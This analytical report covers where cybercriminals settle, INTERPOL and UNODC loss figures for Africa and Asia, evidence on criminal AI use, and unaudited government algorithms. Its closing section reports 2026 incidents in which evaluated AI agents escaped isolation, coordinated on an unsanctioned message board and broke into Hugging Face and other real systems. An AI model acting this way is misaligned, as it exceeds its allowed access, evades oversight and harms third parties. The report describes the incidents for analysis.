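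The ranking has important limits. It measures each country's total cybercrime, so a large country can rank above a small one with more cybercrime per person. Experts could name only five countries, so they would tend to leave out minor ones. The survey was in English, and Bruce and colleagues recruited most participants through personal contacts and referrals. They considered whether political attitudes had affected the scores, a risk that seems highest for Russia and China. The experts also had to ignore hackers working for governments, who can be hard to distinguish from criminals.

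The survey is also five years old and closed a year before ChatGPT appeared. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar are not among its six top-ranked countries, but this does not contradict UNODC's findings. Writing ransomware takes a few very skilled people, while a scam compound needs many workers and a place to keep them, so the two industries may well be based in different countries.

### Why offenders settle where they do

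The table compares five possible causes with these patterns.

| Possible cause | What it explains well | What it explains badly |
|---|---|---|
| Low state capacity | Moves to small states with few investigators | High rankings for the United States, Russia and China |
| Corruption | Large compounds that operate openly for years | Why many corrupt countries have no such industry |
| Protection by the state | Ransomware gangs that work from Russia | Offenders in Romania and the United States |
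| Technical skill | Malicious software from Russia and Ukraine | Compounds staffed by trafficked workers |
| Access to rich victims | Fraud from Nigeria and South Africa against American companies | Differences between countries with equally good internet access |

UNODC calls corruption the "primary enabler" of technology-driven organised crime in Southeast Asia, according to McPherson. This explanation fits the large compounds. Police can find a fortified site with hundreds of workers without digital forensics, so if it stays open for years, they are probably either unwilling to enter it or unable to, as in parts of Myanmar that armed groups control. SC Media also reports collusion between officials and criminal groups, and profits equivalent to a significant share of some countries' national income.

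A small part of the Mekong operations' revenue could outweigh almost anything a donor spends on training. That revenue is an estimated US$43.8 billion a year, close to Cambodia's yearly output. If the operations spent 1 per cent of it on bribes (a made-up share, for illustration), they would spend US$438 million a year, more than 50 times the proposed 2026 budget of the Philippine cybercrime coordinating center.

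Police capacity matters more once the gangs split up. Finding 20 villas among thousands takes informants, financial records and patient investigation, even if every officer is honest. A crackdown on corruption can therefore leave a problem that the police lack the skill to solve.

Enforcement in strong states also helps explain where criminal money goes. Loughlin, in The Diplomat (2025), describes how China's anti-corruption campaign and capital controls pushed grey money abroad after 2012, as investors looked for safer places to keep unregistered wealth. Weak rules in Southeast Asia may be only part of the reason some of that money ended up there.

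State protection probably matters more than low capacity for ransomware. Conti's leaders could attack Costa Rica from Russia without fear of extradition. Russia has capable police and intelligence services, so low capacity is an unlikely explanation. Officials acting for themselves can also protect criminals. The Africa Organised Crime Index, which Lucente cites, rates the influence of criminals embedded in the state as severe in 48 per cent of African countries.

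Skill and access to victims help explain the pattern within Africa. In business email compromise, for example, a fraudster impersonates an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. According to INTERPOL, the security company TrendAI traced 70 per cent of the African cases it detected to South Africa and 29 per cent to Nigeria. These are two of the continent's largest economies, and fraudsters there can write to American and European companies in fluent English. Scam centres are also most common in southern and West Africa. INTERPOL describes southern Africa as the continent's most digitally advanced region and says the region has policies but does not fully implement them. Criminals seem to prefer places with good internet and imperfect policing to places with poor internet and little policing.

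Police may find an offender in a different country from the one where the crime began. Officers in Côte d'Ivoire arrested the main suspect in an inheritance scam that caused an estimated US$1.6 million in losses. INTERPOL reports that the scheme originated in Germany.

Corruption looks like the best-supported main cause of the large compounds, and low state capacity makes it easier for them to relocate. Ransomware depends more on skill and protection from arrest. These judgments rest on cases because the figures do not separate the causes statistically. Bruce and colleagues wanted their index to be used for statistical tests against factors such as education, internet access and income. If AI translation and coding tools let less skilled people commit more profitable crimes, skill could matter less to where offenders settle, and protection from arrest could matter relatively more.

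### How much Africans lose

According to INTERPOL's 2026 assessment, cybercrime losses in Africa rose from US$192 million in 2024 to US$484 million in 2025, while the number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. INTERPOL attributes the increase in victims mainly to AI-assisted scams, stolen passwords and automated manipulation.

These numbers almost certainly describe two police operations rather than the whole continent. When the first Operation Serengeti ended in 2024, INTERPOL announced more than 35,000 victims and losses of nearly US$193 million worldwide. The totals for Serengeti 2.0 in 2025 were 87,858 victims and US$484,965,199 in losses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Interpol-Led African Cybercrime Crackdown Leads to 1209 Arrests*. The assessment cites a Microsoft report for the losses, so the error may predate the assessment.

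| | Serengeti, 2024 | Serengeti 2.0, 2025 | Serengeti 2.0 without the Zambian case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified victims | Over 35,000 | 87,858 | About 22,900 |
| Losses | Nearly US$193 million | US$485 million | About US$185 million |

The Zambian investment fraud accounts for 65,000 of the victims and an estimated US$300 million of the losses. Without it, both totals would have fallen between 2024 and 2025. The increase therefore mostly reflects police finding one very large case. It is not evidence that African losses doubled or that AI caused an increase.

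The same assessment gives a more plausible estimate for the continent of at least US$5 billion in direct damage in 2025. Africa has about 1.5 billion people, so that is at least a little over US$3 per person. UNODC's estimate for East Asia, Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand is roughly US$37 to US$48 per person. The two estimates cover different crimes and are probably based on different methods, but the difference in methods alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

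Most of the gap probably reflects wealth. Average income in the Asia-Pacific group is around seven times Africa's, so people there have much more for a scammer to take. Asia-Pacific losses are 11 to 14 times African losses in dollars, but would be about one and a half to two times as large as a share of income. A small loss can also hurt poor victims more, which dollar totals don't show.

Victims within Africa also seem to be concentrated in the better-connected countries. South Africa accounted for 92 per cent of the ransomware that TrendAI detected on the continent. The true share may be much lower, because a security company sees only the computers it monitors, and South African businesses are probably more likely to pay for monitoring. But attackers also have good reason to prefer companies that depend on computers and can afford a ransom. Some countries may have few recorded victims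 simply because nobody counts them. In INTERPOL's survey, 89 per cent of respondents called underreporting a pervasive problem, and only a handful of African countries require organisations to disclose an incident within three days.

Capacity matters more for local fraud, especially when criminals take over phone numbers to empty mobile-money accounts. Kenya detected 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards in 2025, and thieves took an estimated US$3.8 million from mobile wallets. Such theft is easier where phone companies do not check identities properly, and a regulator can make them check. INTERPOL reports that Nigeria significantly reduced fraud in 2024 by linking phone registrations to its national identity database.

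Fraud then grew in Cameroon, Mali and Tanzania, where criminals exploited weaker identity checks. It seems to have moved there from elsewhere, but the Tanzanian evidence is mixed, because INTERPOL also reports that stricter SIM registration there cut attempted fraud by 19 per cent. Exposure matters too. Kenya has some of the continent's more active regulators, but it still has losses because Kenyans use mobile money so widely that thieves have many accounts to attack.

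### How much of the crime uses AI

INTERPOL's figure of 55 per cent for African cybercrime cases involving AI is almost certainly a share of countries, not of cases. It is the sum of two shares, 8 and 47 per cent, which match three and 17 of the 36 countries surveyed. About 20 police forces had therefore seen AI at least occasionally, but it might have appeared in half of their cases or one in a hundred.

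Other evidence is patchy. The assessment reports a sevenfold rise in African deepfake incidents during 2024, but the figure comes from a company that sells identity checks and may partly reflect better detection. INTERPOL also presents PromptLock, ransomware that uses a language model to write its own code, as an emerging strain, but later explains that it is still a concept that academics created. Fortune quotes UNODC's Inshik Sim on a "huge jump" in AI-generated sexual images of children, but the quote doesn't include a rate.

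Lucente concludes that there is no systematic, comparable evidence on how quickly or widely criminals are adopting AI, or how much it helps them. Criminals clearly use AI, and it very likely makes fraud cheaper. But nobody yet knows whether AI-assisted crime is a larger share of all crime in lower-capacity states than in rich ones. Police with better tools will also recognise AI use more often, so simply comparing recorded cases could make better-equipped countries look worse.

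### Governments that use unchecked systems

A model can harm people even when no one misuses it, for example by wrongly cutting off a family's benefits. Researchers have documented 234 algorithmic systems in Latin America's public sectors, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments over a decade across Latin America and several other regions. Even if each of those had examined a different one of the 234 systems, more than nine in ten systems would have no published independent examination.

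This shows that public scrutiny is rare in Latin America, but not that it is rarer there than elsewhere. The 234 systems are only those that researchers managed to find, so secretive governments are undercounted compared with those that publish their contracts. The list also leaves out private lenders and employers, so it cannot show whether companies or governments use more unchecked systems.

In a well-documented African case, Uganda's police were using street cameras with facial recognition before a regulator could examine them. They bought the network from Huawei for about US$126 million, and after protests in November 2020, they said they had used it to track down suspects. Parliament had passed a data protection law in 2019, but the office that enforces it began work only in 2021.

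The price of the cameras would have paid for the 15-person AI unit in the Kenyan example for about 150 years, so lack of money does not explain why the government chose to buy them before setting up a body to oversee them. Indonesia's police likewise adopted facial recognition before the country's promised ethics council existed. Governments have a motive to delay creating a regulator that might restrict their own police.

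Rich countries have made serious mistakes with automated systems too. The Dutch tax authority, which used a risk-scoring model, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which crudely averaged people's incomes and used no advanced AI, unlawfully demanded repayments from more than 400,000 people. Both countries had courts, auditors and skilled officials, but the errors continued for years.

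In both countries, journalists, courts and official inquiries eventually exposed the harm, and the government compensated people. The institutions behind the Latin American child-welfare audit, by contrast, never released it. These few cases can't prove a general rule, and scandals that nobody exposed are missing from both groups. But low capacity plausibly affects how long a bad system stays in use more than whether a government starts using it.

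### Do companies choose weakly regulated countries?

Some companies have had a clear reason to work in countries with few rules. In 2018 Zimbabwe agreed to a facial recognition project with CloudWalk, a Chinese company that wanted to improve its software on African faces. Few governments with strong privacy laws would have offered their citizens' facial data for that purpose. It is unclear how much data CloudWalk received. Worldcoin is a weaker example because it scanned irises in Europe as well as in countries with few rules.

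More often, a company releases the same product in many countries and spends less on safety where it earns less. Facebook's software for ranking posts helped spread hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar before the army's mass killings in 2017. Facebook eventually had about 18 million users in the country, but in early 2015 it had only two people who could review posts in Burmese, according to a Reuters investigation. The company admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough. No regulator in Myanmar could make it hire more reviewers, though it had not gone there to escape regulation.

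Large American companies usually do not release risky products in weak states before rich countries, as they would if they were mainly looking for weak states. Meta introduced its AI assistant in 2023 in the United States, the world's richest large market, and in the European Union only in March 2025, after a dispute with regulators over training data. Strict rules did affect where Meta released the product, but a rich country still got it early. Grok's missing safeguards also affected people in Britain and the United States as well as Southeast Asia.

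Small suppliers may behave differently, since they can sell to a single ministry without attracting foreign attention. In the best-known public-sector cases, such as those in Buenos Aires and Telangana, the government decided to buy or build the system, and a company then supplied some or all of it. A purchasing rule that required an independent test would therefore cover many of the worst risks without the state regulating the whole market.

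### The agent incidents of 2026

The most serious known failures of advanced AI agents began at leading American companies. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet.

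These failures happened where companies build and test the most capable models, in a country with more AI specialists than any lower-capacity state could employ, so low state capacity does not explain them. A poorer country's AI law would not have applied to the tests, even if the agents had attacked one of its hospitals.

Disclosure also affects this pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic keep detailed records of what their agents do, and outside evaluators and journalists watch both companies closely. As similar agents spread to banks and ministries elsewhere, many of these organisations will keep poorer records. A ministry that gives an agent access to its databases but saves no logs could suffer a smaller version of the same failure without finding out.
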